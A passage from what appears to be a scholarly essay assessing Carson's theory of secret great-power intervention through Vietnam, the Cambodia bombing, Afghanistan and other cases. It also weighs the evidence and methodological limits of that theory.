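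China's deployment had a Soviet audience as well as an American one. Khoo (2010), in *Breaking the Ring of Encirclement*, argues that rivalry with the Soviet Union came to dominate Chinese policy towards Hanoi. In July 1965, Beijing granted Hanoi one billion yuan in aid the day after the Soviets concluded their own agreement. Zhou had described aid to Vietnam the month before as a way of breaking American encirclement, but by mid-1966 Chinese leaders were beginning to see Moscow as the greater threat.

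The troops were part of this contest for Hanoi's loyalty, and China could also pressure Hanoi by withdrawing them. In November 1968, Mao was displeased that Hanoi was negotiating with the Americans and suggested that North Vietnam consider letting some of the troops leave. The last troops went home in July 1970. Xiao and Zhang conclude that China's fluctuating support made Hanoi suspicious of China's intentions, much as Stalin's limited air cover had disappointed Beijing.

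### Soviet missiles and the men who fired them

The Soviet Union was open about the weapons it sent to North Vietnam. Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, visited Hanoi in February 1965, and a joint communiqué promised measures to strengthen North Vietnam's defences. Two months later Le Duan and General Vo Nguyen Giap went to Moscow and asked the leadership to let Soviet citizens fight in Vietnam. According to Xiao and Zhang, the leadership agreed.

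Anti-aircraft missiles and specialists to service them began arriving in April. CherriesWriter's *How the Soviets fought against the Americans in Vietnam* (2022), a popular account on a veterans' blog, says that Moscow supplied 95 S-75 missile systems and sent more than 10,000 military specialists during the war. The missiles were obviously Soviet, so Moscow could conceal only who was operating them. This was easier than concealing Soviet pilots had been in Korea, because an American airman might see a pilot's face or hear him on the radio, but he could not see or hear the crew that fired a missile.

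Moscow announced the equipment it sent but said little about the crews, so it could compete with China for Hanoi's gratitude without admitting that its soldiers were killing Americans. Schelling thought enemies could recognise conspicuous limits without discussing them. The line between sending equipment and sending men is that kind of limit, and Moscow crossed it away from public view.

The evidence on the crews is poor. In the Goddard roundtable, Reiter points out that there is still no official account of what the Soviet Union did in Vietnam, and no reliable estimate of how many of its troops served or died there. Historians do not know how much Soviet personnel operated the missiles themselves rather than training Vietnamese crews, or how much combat flying they did. The figure of 10,000 "specialists" does not help much, because the term could cover instructors, mechanics or men firing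 at American aircraft.

Reiter adds that records of covert interventions tend to be thinnest where the intervention was small or the government authoritarian. The Soviet intervention in Vietnam was small, and the Soviet government was authoritarian. For Korea, researchers can compare the Soviet air corps's own report with what the CIA believed at the time, but for Vietnam they have no good answer even to how large a secret Washington was keeping.

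Moscow's reasons for secrecy are somewhat clearer. The historian Ilya Gaiduk, whose work Xiao and Zhang summarise, found that Soviet leaders feared the war would spread beyond Indochina. They therefore armed North Vietnam while secretly urging it to negotiate. Admitting that it was fighting the United States would have made it harder for Moscow to act as a go-between.

Washington wanted Soviet diplomatic help, at least over Laos, so it had a reason not to embarrass Moscow. It may also have feared that hawks would demand a response. Korea makes that likely, but it would be circular to infer the motive from Korea and then count Vietnam as a second case in Carson's favour.

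### The secret bombing of Cambodia

Cambodia was officially neutral, but North Vietnamese forces and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas of the South, had bases just inside its border. American aircraft had been attacking targets there on a small scale since 1965 and had dropped 214 tons of bombs by the end of 1968. *Top Secret* (Halperin and Hoffman, 1977) recounts that President Nixon and about six senior advisers approved a much larger bombing raid on 16 March 1969. Two days later, 48 B-52s bombed a base area in the "Fish Hook", a piece of Cambodia that juts into Vietnam.

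That attack was code-named Breakfast. Snack, Lunch, Dinner, Supper and Dessert followed, and the whole campaign was called Operation Menu. In 14 months the B-52s made more than 3,600 individual flights and dropped about 110,000 tons of bombs.

The military hid the bombing of Cambodia even from much of its own bureaucracy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia*, the military briefed crews on targets in South Vietnam and then redirected them in flight. Officials destroyed the records of the real strikes and filed reports that the bombers had hit the original targets. None of this was meant to deceive the North Vietnamese. The magazine quotes a judgement that the enemy "had to know all about" the strikes.

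The bombing was meant to destroy bases and supplies, but Nixon and Kissinger, then his national security adviser, also wanted it to send Hanoi a message. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation MENU Begins*, an official American account, says the administration hoped to show resolve and press Hanoi to negotiate more seriously. The Nation describes a more alarming message, that Nixon was "mad" and unpredictable. In either version, Hanoi was supposed to infer that the new president would attack places his predecessor had largely spared, and might go further.

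Hanoi did not protest the bombing of its bases. It could hardly do so without admitting that they were in a neutral country. Yet it had much to gain from speaking, since proof that Nixon was secretly widening the war would have helped the large American anti-war movement. If hiding an intervention from doves gives the enemy a reason to expose it, Hanoi must have thought that the admission would hurt it more than the propaganda would help.

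Despite the secrecy, the *New York Times* reported the bombing of Cambodia on 9 May 1969, in a front-page article by its military correspondent, William Beecher, headed "Raids in Cambodia by U.S. Unprotested". According to HISTORY.com's *Reporter breaks news of secret bombing in Cambodia*, Kissinger asked J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, within hours to find Beecher's sources. Over the next two years the FBI tapped the telephones of reporters and members of Kissinger's own staff.

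Without official confirmation, the story faded. The public learned what had happened only in July 1973, at Senate hearings, after Hal Knight, a former Air Force officer, told senators about the false reports. Congress forced an end to all American bombing of Cambodia on 15 August, amid calls for Nixon's impeachment.

### Was Cambodia a signal or a deception?

Carson and Yarhi-Milo cite the bombing but do not test their theory on it. Carson's chapter "The Vietnam War (1964–1968)" in *Secret Wars* ends before the bombing began. So neither work shows that Nixon kept the bombing secret to signal or to limit the war.

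In Kissinger's account, which fits Carson's argument fairly well, the bombing stayed secret because the American, North Vietnamese and Cambodian governments all found secrecy convenient. He wrote in his memoirs that the administration had planned to acknowledge the bombing once Hanoi or Cambodia reacted, and that Hanoi never protested. Prince Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's ruler, was having doubts about his arrangement with the Vietnamese communists, and an American announcement would have pressured him to object.

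Some of this is believable, but Beecher's article gave the administration an obvious chance to acknowledge the bombing, and officials looked for his sources instead. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had wanted to make the bombing public from the start. Sihanouk's embarrassment stopped being a reason for secrecy in March 1970, when a coup removed him. American ground troops entered Cambodia openly that spring, and the new government wanted American help. Secrecy had little left to limit by then, yet officials hid Operation Menu for three more years.

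Fear of doves explains this persistence much better. When the war in Cambodia became public in 1970, it set off protests at American universities, and National Guard troops killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio. Nixon had good reason to expect opposition in 1969, and by 1973 ending the secrecy would also have required him to admit to the false records.

The legal explanation also has some support. The Nation notes that the bombing after May 1970, Operation Freedom Deal, was less covert and the administration justified it by citing requests from the Cambodian government. Doves were at least as angry in 1970 as a year earlier, so these requests seem to have made Nixon somewhat more willing to admit the bombing.

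Nixon probably had different motives for bombing and for hiding the bombing. He may well have bombed partly to show resolve, which he could do without telling Congress because Hanoi would notice the bombing anyway. But that motive doesn't explain the false reports or the wiretaps, which were aimed at Americans. If Hanoi understood this, the secrecy may have weakened the signal by revealing how little Nixon thought his own public would tolerate.

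Little evidence suggests that the signal worked. The North Vietnamese kept their bases in Cambodia, and in the spring of 1970 Nixon sent troops to attack them.

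## What did American aid to the Afghan rebels tell Moscow?

In Afghanistan, the superpowers reversed the roles they had played in Vietnam. From December 1979, the Soviet Union fought openly, with about 100,000 troops, to keep a communist government in power in Kabul. The United States armed the mujahideen, the guerrillas fighting that government, but would not admit it. But both superpowers had been acting secretly in Afghanistan for months before the Soviet army arrived.

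### Moscow's own secret

Afghan communists seized power in April 1978, and their reforms soon provoked a revolt. In March 1979 part of an Afghan army division joined the rebels. President Nur Muhammad Taraki asked Soviet representatives for equipment and rations, and mentioned "as if in passing" that he might need ground and air support. According to the transcript in the Bukovsky Archive's *Afghan situation (17-18 Mar ’79, Pb)* (2016), a speaker told the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, that this could only mean Soviet forces. For the time being, Moscow sent equipment and advisers.

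Moscow also tried to change the Afghan government quietly. *Afghanistan* (Galster, 2001), an essay based on declassified American documents and interviews, describes how Soviet officials approached former members of the monarchy about joining the government. Soviet bloc diplomats kept the American embassy informed of these efforts. By August, American intelligence had learned that Moscow meant to back Taraki against his more brutal rival, Hafizullah Amin, but Amin arrested Taraki and had him killed.

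In the first week of December, two Soviet battalions flew quietly into an airbase near Kabul. The main force followed on Christmas Eve. Within days Soviet troops had killed Amin, and Moscow had installed Babrak Karmal, an Afghan communist it had been hiding. On 31 December, *Politbiuro Report on Afghanistan* (Andropov, Gromyko and colleagues, 1979) described Amin's overthrow as an armed operation with broad support from Afghan workers and soldiers. The signatories included the head of the KGB and the defence minister, who knew this account was false.

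Most of this secrecy was meant to achieve surprise, and Moscow dropped it once the army was in place. The story about Amin stayed useful for longer, because an army that Afghans had welcomed was easier to justify than one that had killed their president. Neither kind of secrecy had much to do with keeping the war small.

### The first American aid

American officials began discussing aid to the rebels in the spring of 1979. One Pentagon official wondered whether keeping the revolt going might draw the Soviets into a Vietnam of their own. A few days later, an intelligence officer warned that substantial aid might cause a bigger Soviet intervention than Moscow intended. The historian Conor Tobin, whose research VOA Zimbabwe summarises, found that the administration decided against sending weapons because they might "provoke vigorous Soviet countermeasures". On 3 July, President Carter approved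 up to $695,000 for cash, medical equipment, radio transmitters and propaganda.

Some writers have since claimed that this aid was meant to lure the Soviets into Afghanistan. The American record is too incomplete to rule that out, but $695,000 was very little money for that purpose, and Tobin's documents show officials worrying about provoking Moscow.

The Soviet invasion removed American officials' main reason for holding back. On 28 December, they considered a finding, the presidential authorisation that covert action requires, to send the rebels lethal equipment "either directly or through third countries". The finding is attached to National Security Archive's *Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979). At that meeting David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, warned that the aid could endanger the Americans still in Kabul once it became known, so he evidently did not expect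 it to stay secret.

### Weapons from somewhere else

Around May 1980, Spiers described the early programme to the new secretary of state in *Briefing Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*. The CIA supplied Soviet-made rifles, machine guns, mines and anti-tank rockets, first from its own reserves and then from the international arms market. American aircraft carried them to Saudi Arabia, and Saudi aircraft took them on to Pakistan. Pakistanis trained the rebels, and no Americans in Pakistan took part in the training or handled the supplies. The CIA was also buying anti-aircraft missiles, through intermediaries, from a source in Bulgaria, one of Moscow's closest allies.

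Soviet weapons were also practical, since the rebels could use them alongside those they captured. But Galster makes clear that the CIA also wanted to be able to deny American involvement.

The programme depended on Pakistan. Officials at a White House meeting in early 1980 suggested that the strength of the resistance would depend partly on how much covert support came through Pakistan, according to minutes published by the Wilson Center. General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, used this dependence to take control of the programme. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA analyst, said at Brookings in 2014 that Zia decided which groups received which weapons, and that teams from Zia's intelligence service, the ISI, commanded rebels on the battlefield. Pakistan was therefore running its own covert intervention, partly with American money.

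Pakistan also had the most to lose. By the spring of 1980, Egypt had donated 15 shoulder-held launchers for Soviet-made SA-7 anti-aircraft missiles and a small supply of missiles, but Zia hesitated to pass them on. Spiers reported that Zia saw them as a major escalation that might provoke a sharp Soviet reaction. Preble (2019), in *Covert Wars, To What End?*, a review of Carson's book and another on covert regime change, says American officials kept the aid out of view because they feared that exposing Pakistan's role might lead the Soviets to attack Pakistan.

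The rival explanations for secrecy fit this case rather poorly. Doves were not much of an obstacle, since Congress repeatedly voted more money than the White House had asked for. The law was not much of an obstacle either, because Washington could claim to be helping a country resist an invasion. The remaining explanation is escalation, in a slightly different form from Carson's usual one. The more immediate danger was that Moscow would punish a weaker neighbour for letting the weapons through, rather than that American and Soviet hawks would drive each other into a world war.

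### How the secret came out

The programme stayed secret for about seven weeks. In mid-February 1980 the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* reported on it, citing White House officials. Spiers wrote that an outraged Zia threatened to stop cooperating if there were any more leaks.

Many more leaks followed, and Zia kept cooperating. Anybody who read a newspaper could work out that the United States was aiding the rebels. MERIP's *The CIA in Afghanistan* (1986) lists press sources from the *Chicago Tribune* in July 1981 to the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* in June 1986. President Reagan received rebel leaders in the Oval Office in 1983. In 1984 Congress passed a resolution calling for "effective" material aid to the rebels, and some legislators used it to press for more money and better weapons.

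Officials continued to avoid the subject of arms. In the autumn of 1985, the State Department drafted a reply to a citizen who had written to Reagan about Afghanistan. The draft, now in the Reagan Library, described the policy as "support to victims of Soviet tyranny", which could mean humanitarian aid or weapons.

American officials were much keener to publicise the Soviet side of the war than their own. Few reporters could reach the fighting, so an American official in Islamabad read them extracts from the Kabul embassy's reports every week, which they attributed to "Western diplomatic sources". Galster recounts that Congress even paid to train Afghan rebels as television and newspaper journalists.

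Zia's anger explains some of the reticence. Another reason, unrelated to escalation, was the rebels' credibility. In 1981 the American embassy in Pakistan warned that overly visible American money for Afghan refugees would damage that credibility by drawing attention to American influence over the revolt. The same must have been true of weapons. The mujahideen called the government they were fighting a foreign puppet, and could have faced the same charge if Washington had publicly acknowledged supporting them.

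### From harassment to victory

American aid grew from $695,000 in 1979 to between $20 million and $30 million in 1980, and Galster puts it at nearly $700 million by 1987. Saudi Arabia matched American spending. The Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin, Issue 14/15* cites an estimate by Milton Bearden, the CIA's station chief in Pakistan, that the rebels' sponsors were delivering about 60,000 tons of supplies a year at the peak in 1986–87.

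At first, few American officials thought the rebels could win. They hoped to keep Soviet troops tied down until the occupation became too great a burden. In March 1985 Reagan signed a directive, *U.S. Policy, Programs and Strategy in Afghanistan*, that made the removal of Soviet forces the ultimate goal. It called for improving the rebels' military performance and bringing news of the war to the Soviet public. According to the journalist Steve Coll's *Anatomy of a Victory*, reprinted by Global Issues, the improved aid included satellite intelligence, intercepted Soviet communications and plastic explosives for sabotage in cities.

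### Why the Stinger was different

Most of all, the rebels lacked a way to shoot down Soviet helicopters. In 1984 Charlie Wilson, a Texas congressman, added $50 million to the programme and persuaded the CIA to buy Swiss-designed Oerlikon anti-aircraft weapons. The CIA bought British Blowpipe missiles the next year. Both weapons were obviously not Soviet, but neither was American.

The Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile, was American. Schelling's argument about limits suggests why this mattered. A few more rifles would only have increased the amount of aid, but the first American-made weapon would cross a line everyone could see, and a captured one would be hard to explain away.

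The CIA was the main opponent of sending American-made weapons. Galster reports that its deputy director, John McMahon, and other officials had warned Congress that too large an operation might provoke Soviet retaliation against Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s* reports that Senator Dennis DeConcini raised a different objection in Congress, that an anti-American guerrilla could use a Stinger to destroy an American aircraft.

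Several members of Congress and officials at the State and Defense departments wanted the missile anyway, and in 1986 they won. A congressional staff member later said they had finally gotten the CIA to do something it had never done before.

Washington had probably become less afraid of provoking Moscow because it had sent Soviet-designed missiles, then Swiss weapons, then British ones, and the Soviet army had not invaded Pakistan. Deniability also mattered less after six years of newspaper stories about the aid. And Washington now wanted the Soviets out of Afghanistan, where before it had wanted only to harass them, so it had more reason to take risks.

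Zia's change of mind mattered at least as much, since Pakistan faced most of the danger. The National Interest's *How to Win Covert Wars* says he "abandoned caution" in 1986, and Riedel credits him, rather than Washington, with deciding when the Stinger would enter the war. The rebels began using it that September.

### What Moscow knew and what it did

Soviet leaders knew about the aid. Bukovsky Archive's *CWIHP translations, 1*, a list of translated Soviet documents, includes an October 1980 report on "foreign interference" in Afghanistan that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, sent to the party leadership. Washington hid its part, but Moscow had good reason to talk about the aid because it had justified its own intervention as help against outside interference. The two sides therefore weren't tacitly colluding as they had in Korea.

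The peace talks are better evidence of what Moscow understood. From 1982, a United Nations mediator shuttled between Pakistan and the Kabul government to discuss a deal in which Soviet troops would leave and Pakistan would stop letting weapons through. Moscow was negotiating over the supply line long before Washington admitted to supplying the rebels.

In March 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that the number of rebel groups was not falling, the enemy was not laying down its weapons, and the talks with Pakistan were going slowly (transcript in Bukovsky Archive, *Withdrawal from Afghanistan (10 March ’83, Pb §6)*, 2016). These remarks describe a stalemate, but they don't show how much of it he blamed on the Americans.

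Moscow and Kabul answered the aid partly inside Pakistan. KHAD, the Afghan government's security service, gave money and weapons to border tribes, whose militias attacked the rebels' supply operations. Galster thinks this campaign was a key to the Kabul government's survival. It suited the conditions because Pakistan could not easily retaliate against its own tribesmen. By 1987 the pressure was more direct. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 270* (1987) noted increased Soviet military activity along and across the Pakistani border while Moscow was making new peace proposals.

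From 1985 rebels also crossed the Amu Darya river to raid Soviet Central Asia. Riedel says Zia decided on the raids, while Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, recalled that the agency's director had encouraged them.

By 1988 the two superpowers were discussing their arms supplies almost openly. Secretary of State George Shultz proposed that both stop supplying their Afghan clients when the Soviet withdrawal began. When Moscow refused, Washington insisted on an unwritten understanding that it could arm the rebels for as long as Moscow armed Kabul. In April both governments guaranteed an agreement at Geneva and pledged to stop interfering in Afghanistan, but they continued to arm their clients.

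### Did the aid show resolve?

One aim of the White House's 1985 directive was to show Moscow "firmness of purpose". The White House reasoned that ending the aid would signal to the Soviets, and to anti-communist rebels on three continents, that American resistance was not firm. So officials thought they could not end the programme without looking weak, even though deniable aid is supposed to be easy to abandon. Secrecy did not prevent this problem, because the people whose opinion worried them already knew about the aid.

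Unrecoverable spending was by far the strongest in Afghanistan of the three sources of credibility that Carson and Yarhi-Milo identify. The first $695,000 gave Moscow almost no evidence of American resolve, because an irresolute government could easily have spent it. After eight years of increases, the aid had reached nearly $700 million a year, which an irresolute government would have been much less likely to spend.

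The risk of Soviet retaliation was real, but Pakistan carried most of it. When Zia accepted the missiles, he showed a good deal about his own resolve but less about Reagan's. Washington backed him with a six-year package of economic and military aid, which made Pakistan the third-largest recipient of American assistance. The package was public, so Moscow must have learned something about Reagan's resolve from it too.

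Reagan took hardly any political risk at home by aiding the rebels. Ford had defied a reluctant Congress over Angola, and it then cut off the money, whereas Congress kept pushing for more aid to the Afghan rebels. Reagan's decisions therefore showed less personal daring than Ford's, but Moscow had much less reason to hope that anyone would reverse them. Afghanistan suggests that broad support at home can be better evidence of staying power than a leader's willingness to ignore opposition. It also qualifies Weeks's view that the public was too weary of war to press for more, since Congress did press for more weapons and money, though not for American troops.

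Elie Krakowski, who worked on Afghanistan at the Pentagon under Reagan, called American aid and strategy half-hearted, according to the Wilson Center's bulletin. Moscow may have seen them the same way in the early years. The United States also sent many public signals alongside the aid, including economic sanctions, the boycott of the 1980 Moscow Olympics, and Carter's warning that it would defend the Persian Gulf by force. Nobody has found a way to separate the effect of the aid from the effect of these signals.

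The Stinger missile shows how easily the aid can be given too much credit. American officials thought it effective, and one Pentagon report claimed that it forced more changes in Soviet air tactics in six months than the previous seven years of war had. But documents published by the National Security Archive date the Soviet decision to withdraw to as early as October 1985, almost a year before the first Stinger was fired. Galster, who wrote before the Soviet archives opened, dates the decision to late 1986. The missile might still have affected the pace of the withdrawal. *Politburo on Afghanistan* (Chernyaev, 1986) records the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complaining in November 1986 about losing time in a war that had lasted six years and that everybody was getting used to.

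The aid very probably persuaded Moscow that the rebels would not run out of weapons. This showed a limited kind of resolve, which may have been all that Washington needed. There is little sign that the aid persuaded Soviet leaders that Americans would fight for Afghanistan, and the United States had no intention of doing so.

### Did denial keep the war from spreading?

The Soviet Union never invaded Pakistan or mounted an all-out attack on the rebels' camps there. The fighting spread into Pakistan's border areas and Soviet territory, but it stayed well short of the regional war that officials had feared.

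Whether Washington's denials restrained Moscow is hard to test. Washington never clearly dropped them, so there is no period of acknowledged aid to compare with the rest. But the public did learn more about the aid, and the weapons came to look more American. If limited publicity and less recognizably American weapons had been restraining Moscow, Soviet pressure on Pakistan should have risen as these conditions changed. It had risen by 1987, after the Stinger arrived. But the volume of aid was also at its peak, and Moscow was trying to get better terms for leaving, so greater visibility, more aid or Soviet bargaining could each explain the rise.

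Moscow had other good reasons to leave Pakistan mostly alone. It could not control Afghanistan with 100,000 troops, and Pakistan was far larger. An attack might have brought in the United States and would have wrecked the Geneva talks. Soviet records could help distinguish these motives, because each should have left different evidence.

| What may have restrained Moscow | What Soviet records should show if it did |
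|---|---|
| American denial | Leaders citing the lack of an admission as a reason not to retaliate, and reconsidering after the leaks of February 1980 or the first Stinger attacks |
| Fear of war with the United States | Warnings that Washington would defend Pakistan, whether or not it admitted arming the rebels |
| Shortage of troops | Military plans for attacking Pakistan that commanders rejected as too costly |
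| The wish to leave | Proposals to strike Pakistan that leaders turned down to protect the talks, mostly after October 1985 |

Records of a rejected plan to bomb the camps would be the most useful find, if they included the reasons for rejecting it. Minutes in which Soviet leaders only complained about American weapons would not help, because the leaders would have complained under any of these explanations.

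The American record is also incomplete. The U.S. State Department's *Ronald Reagan Administration (1981–1989)*, the index to its official document series, lists both volumes on Afghanistan as still being cleared for release. On present evidence, fear of Soviet retaliation explains why Washington and Zia wanted secrecy in 1980, but there is much less reason to think that secrecy protected Pakistan. By late 1986 the rebels could shoot down Soviet aircraft with American-made missiles, and Moscow was already looking for a way out of the war.

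## How well does the historical record support the theory?

By Carson's own count, his theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions in his four main case studies, a figure Schuessler cites in the Goddard roundtable. These cover the Spanish Civil War and the wars in Korea, Vietnam (up to 1968) and Afghanistan (up to 1986). Each war includes several interventions because several outside powers took part.

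An intervention counts towards the 12 only if the theory is right about both the outcome (roughly, what governments did, such as intervening covertly or keeping a rival's secret) and the process (roughly, why they did it). Arbitter (2020) explains in *Book Review* that Carson relies on declassified intelligence reports and officials' correspondence to establish the process.

A government that wants surprise or fears doves will also act covertly, so covert action alone is weak evidence for the theory. The case for it therefore depends mostly on the documents, which are open to interpretation. Preble quotes John Davies, a State Department official, who expected Soviet leaders to be wary of sending troops to Korea because they were playing with "the volatile fire of American democracy". Paul Nitze, who ran the department's policy planning staff, worried that hawks would push the United States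 into a wider war. Both men plainly took hawks seriously. But Preble also quotes a State Department memo that recommended staying free to take limited action against Soviet forces without a declaration of war from Congress. A president who wants to fight without asking Congress has a reason for secrecy even if there is no danger of escalation.

Schuessler does not name the four failures, though he praises Carson for being open about weak evidence. China's entry into Korea and the Soviet army's arrival in Afghanistan both seem to fit the theory poorly, because each was initially kept secret to achieve surprise. Carson himself uses the Chinese case as an example of secrecy for that purpose.

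Sixteen cases is also a small sample. Even if the cases were independent and drawn at random, 12 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. They were not drawn at random, and they are not independent, because interventions in the same war respond to the same dangers and to each other. It would help to know how many of the 16 the rival explanations get right, but Schuessler doesn't say.

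### Spain before the atomic bomb

The Spanish Civil War began in 1936, when part of the army rebelled against the Republic. Germany and Italy helped the rebels, the Soviet Union helped the Republic, and all three hid at least part of their involvement. According to the records that Winter-Levy describes, the German officials who took care not to rouse British and French hawks were also tracking the Soviet intervention. Carson adds in the Goddard roundtable that Nazi Germany colluded to keep secret a covert intervention it had detected.

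This is useful evidence because nobody had nuclear weapons yet. If governments had hidden their interventions only after 1945, fear of nuclear war might have been enough to explain the secrecy. The German records also show that Hitler's dictatorship worried about public opinion in other countries, which the theory requires but few people would expect.

But the records don't show that Germany wanted to keep wars limited in general. Hitler started a European war over Poland within months of the rebels' victory in Spain. A government that only wanted to avoid fighting Britain and France before it was ready would have taken the same precautions. Germany was trying to control escalation in either case, but if its motive was delay, the restraint could only be temporary, and a rival who took it as a sign of limited aims would have made a serious mistake.

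The stakes were also modest for the outside powers. Preble points out that none of the three regimes needed a particular side to win in Spain in order to survive. This fits Schuessler's suspicion that governments fight secretly mostly in wars they can tolerate losing.

### Iran in occupied Iraq

After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Iran secretly supplied weapons to Shiite militias there. This case is not one of the 16 because Carson discusses it only briefly in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Secret Wars*, and calls the chapter's findings preliminary.

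At first Washington did roughly what the theory predicts. Carson told E-International Relations that the US colluded "for a time" over Iran's role. In 2007, however, the Bush administration publicised what Iran was doing.

Preble thinks the result counts against Carson. Americans now knew that Iran had helped kill hundreds, perhaps thousands, of their soldiers, yet there was no surge of support for escalation, let alone for attacking Iran. He argues that if voters were as hawkish as the theory assumes, the news should have made them more eager for war.

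Carson has a partial answer. In the roundtable he agrees with Schuessler that timing matters, and says leaders may have most to fear from looking restrained early in a war, before its limits are settled. By 2007 the occupation of Iraq was four years old. A president could also fear hawkish elites, such as a few senators, even if most voters wanted to bring the troops home. Preble himself thinks elites are often more hawkish than the public, and cites his colleague Emma Ashford, who blames political opponents and the news media for pushing cautious leaders into action.

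The reversal is harder to explain. Preble describes it as an attempt to shift public sentiment, but an administration afraid of hawks is unlikely to have tried to create more of them. Perhaps it had come to think that war with Iran was unlikely, or cared more about pressuring Tehran. Either explanation is compatible with the theory, which predicts silence only when both sides fear escalation. But if we treat the administration's silence as evidence that it feared escalation, and its disclosures as evidence that the fear had faded, no behaviour could count against the theory. Only records of what officials expected could settle the matter.

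Washington's disclosures did not lead to a war with Iran, so the earlier silence may have been unnecessary. The case shows that exposing a rival doesn't always force a government to escalate, though a single case can't establish that disclosure is generally safe.

### The wars that are missing

Carson's theory covers only wars that "have not escalated to a large scale" (quoted in Schuessler). This limit is reasonable for studying why leaders choose secrecy, but it is a serious problem for judging whether secrecy works, because it excludes the wars in which secrecy might have failed.

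Suppose there are 100 dangerous local wars, and governments hide their part in 50 of them. If 10 of the hidden wars and 10 of the open ones grow into large wars, secrecy has made no difference. But a historian who studies only the wars that stayed small will find 40 in which governments hid their part, and could easily conclude that secrecy kept those wars from growing.

A proper test needs hidden interventions that led to larger wars and ones that didn't, and the same for open interventions. Large wars are rare, so there will be very few examples of either kind of intervention leading to one. Researchers could learn more by studying smaller increases in violence, which Carson's definition of escalation excludes. For example, they could check whether a government bombs new targets in the month after it detects a rival's troops.

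Relatedly, Arbitter thinks the criteria for applying the theory are so narrow that they leave little room to rebut it. He sees this as a drawback of Carson's caution, and would like to see the theory tested over a longer period, even without the large declassified archives that make the twentieth century attractive to study.

### What the archives leave out

Archives are also a biased sample of what governments did. States often want to keep an operation secret after it ends, and may destroy the records. Reiter expects the gaps to be worst for dictatorships, and cites a study which found that scholars may have underestimated how much democracy reduces terrorism, because authoritarian governments are better at hiding attacks on their own soil.

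The same bias may affect Carson's finding that major powers almost always detect each other's covert interventions. Historians usually learn about these interventions from a government that detected them or from one that later opened its files. If no rival noticed an intervention and the government behind it destroyed its records, historians probably don't know about it. The true detection rate is therefore probably lower than the rate among known cases, though nobody can say by how much.

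Statistical analysis can't easily solve this problem. Carson says that, if his findings are correct, two widely used datasets on international conflict, Militarized Interstate Disputes and Correlates of War, misrecord who fought whom because their compilers relied heavily on public sources. Reiter and his colleagues have begun to correct such data. Carson mentions two little-known interventions: a token force that Norway secretly sent to the Vietnam War, and the much larger Soviet military aid to China in its war with Japan in the 1930s. The Soviet case would make a good test because it lies outside the four wars Carson studied and carried a real risk of war between two major powers.

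### Dictators, democracies and danger

Weeks objects that dictators may both take more risks and keep secrets more easily. This would undermine a comparison between countries, such as one between Hitler's Germany and Truman's America, but she concedes that it matters less for comparisons within a single case. Johnson fought openly in Vietnam and covertly in Laos, and since the United States was a democracy throughout, something other than the type of government must explain the difference.

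Carson's reply about collusion also supports his theory. Nazi Germany and the United States both kept quiet about interventions they had detected, so both dictatorships and democracies collude. This is better evidence than his list of leaders who intervened covertly, because Weeks's argument doesn't explain why a democracy would help a dictatorship keep a secret.

The evidence from democracies is narrow, though. Weeks finds covert interventions by a democracy in the book's accounts of Korea, Laos and Afghanistan, and all of them are American. Winter-Levy observes that even the United States and Britain differ in their press laws and in how far reporters defer to the government. If leaders use secrecy to hide things from hawks, those with a more deferential press should find it more useful and rely on it more. Carson pays little attention to such differences.

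His replies don't fully deal with the problem that leaders choose their own risks. He is right that rivals and third countries also affect how dangerous a war becomes. But if trusting a rival to stay silent encourages leaders to intervene, as he acknowledges, then they expect secrecy before they take the risk of intervening. The historical record would show danger and secrecy together, as the theory predicts, even though the danger had not caused the secrecy.

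To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher would need to know when leaders first discussed concealment. If they had already settled on the operation and then looked for ways to hide it, Carson's account is the better one. If they approved it only because they thought they could hide it, secrecy made the war more dangerous at first and less dangerous only later.

### Sixty-four attempts to change a government

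Most covert action takes place outside the kind of war that Carson studies. In her 2017 review of *Covert Communication*, O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts to change a foreign government during the Cold War and 6 overt ones. Her 2018 book, *Covert Regime Change*, gives the covert total as 64. The difference may come from two operations, against Syria and Grenada, that the book's table marks as aborted before they began.

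The attempts include assassination plots, coups, election interference and aid to armed rebels. In 25 of the 64 covert cases, the side Washington supported came to power.

The targets of the covert attempts give some indication of how many were meant as signals, though a count can't show this directly. Fear of a world war is most plausible as a reason for secrecy in the 23 attempts aimed at the Soviet Union and its allies. Even if it explains all 23, they make up a little over a third of the total. In most of the others, according to O'Rourke, Washington stayed covert because the stakes were too low to justify an invasion.

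The list also includes long operations in Italy and Japan. The United States had publicly promised to defend both countries, so it hardly needed secret operations to show Moscow that it cared about them.

Many of the operations would also have embarrassed the United States regardless of how Moscow reacted. According to Preble, 44 of the 64 operations supported authoritarian forces, and at least six tried to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian regime. O'Rourke argues that acting covertly lets a government go against the values it professes. That motive is closer to Poznansky's explanation, which stresses hypocrisy, than to Carson's, which stresses hawks.

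Carson can fairly reply that his theory was never about these cases, and Carson and Yarhi-Milo accept that not every covert operation is a signal. O'Rourke's figures suggest that both theories describe a minority of American covert action, though they don't refute either one.

Washington made 64 covert attempts in 43 years, about three every two years, under presidents of both parties and against targets of every size. If it did this so routinely, Moscow had little reason to see any single operation as a sign of unusual resolve, because an irresolute government was quite likely to do it too. A programme would have stood out only if it was much larger than usual, like the later aid to the Afghan rebels. The choice of covert over overt means would have been equally weak evidence of restraint, because Washington chose covert means more than nine times out of ten.

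Leaks make the historical record harder to interpret. O'Rourke found that most of the operations failed to stay secret, so Moscow must have learned of many that Washington had hoped to conceal. Moscow could still draw conclusions from those operations, but Washington did not intend them as messages.

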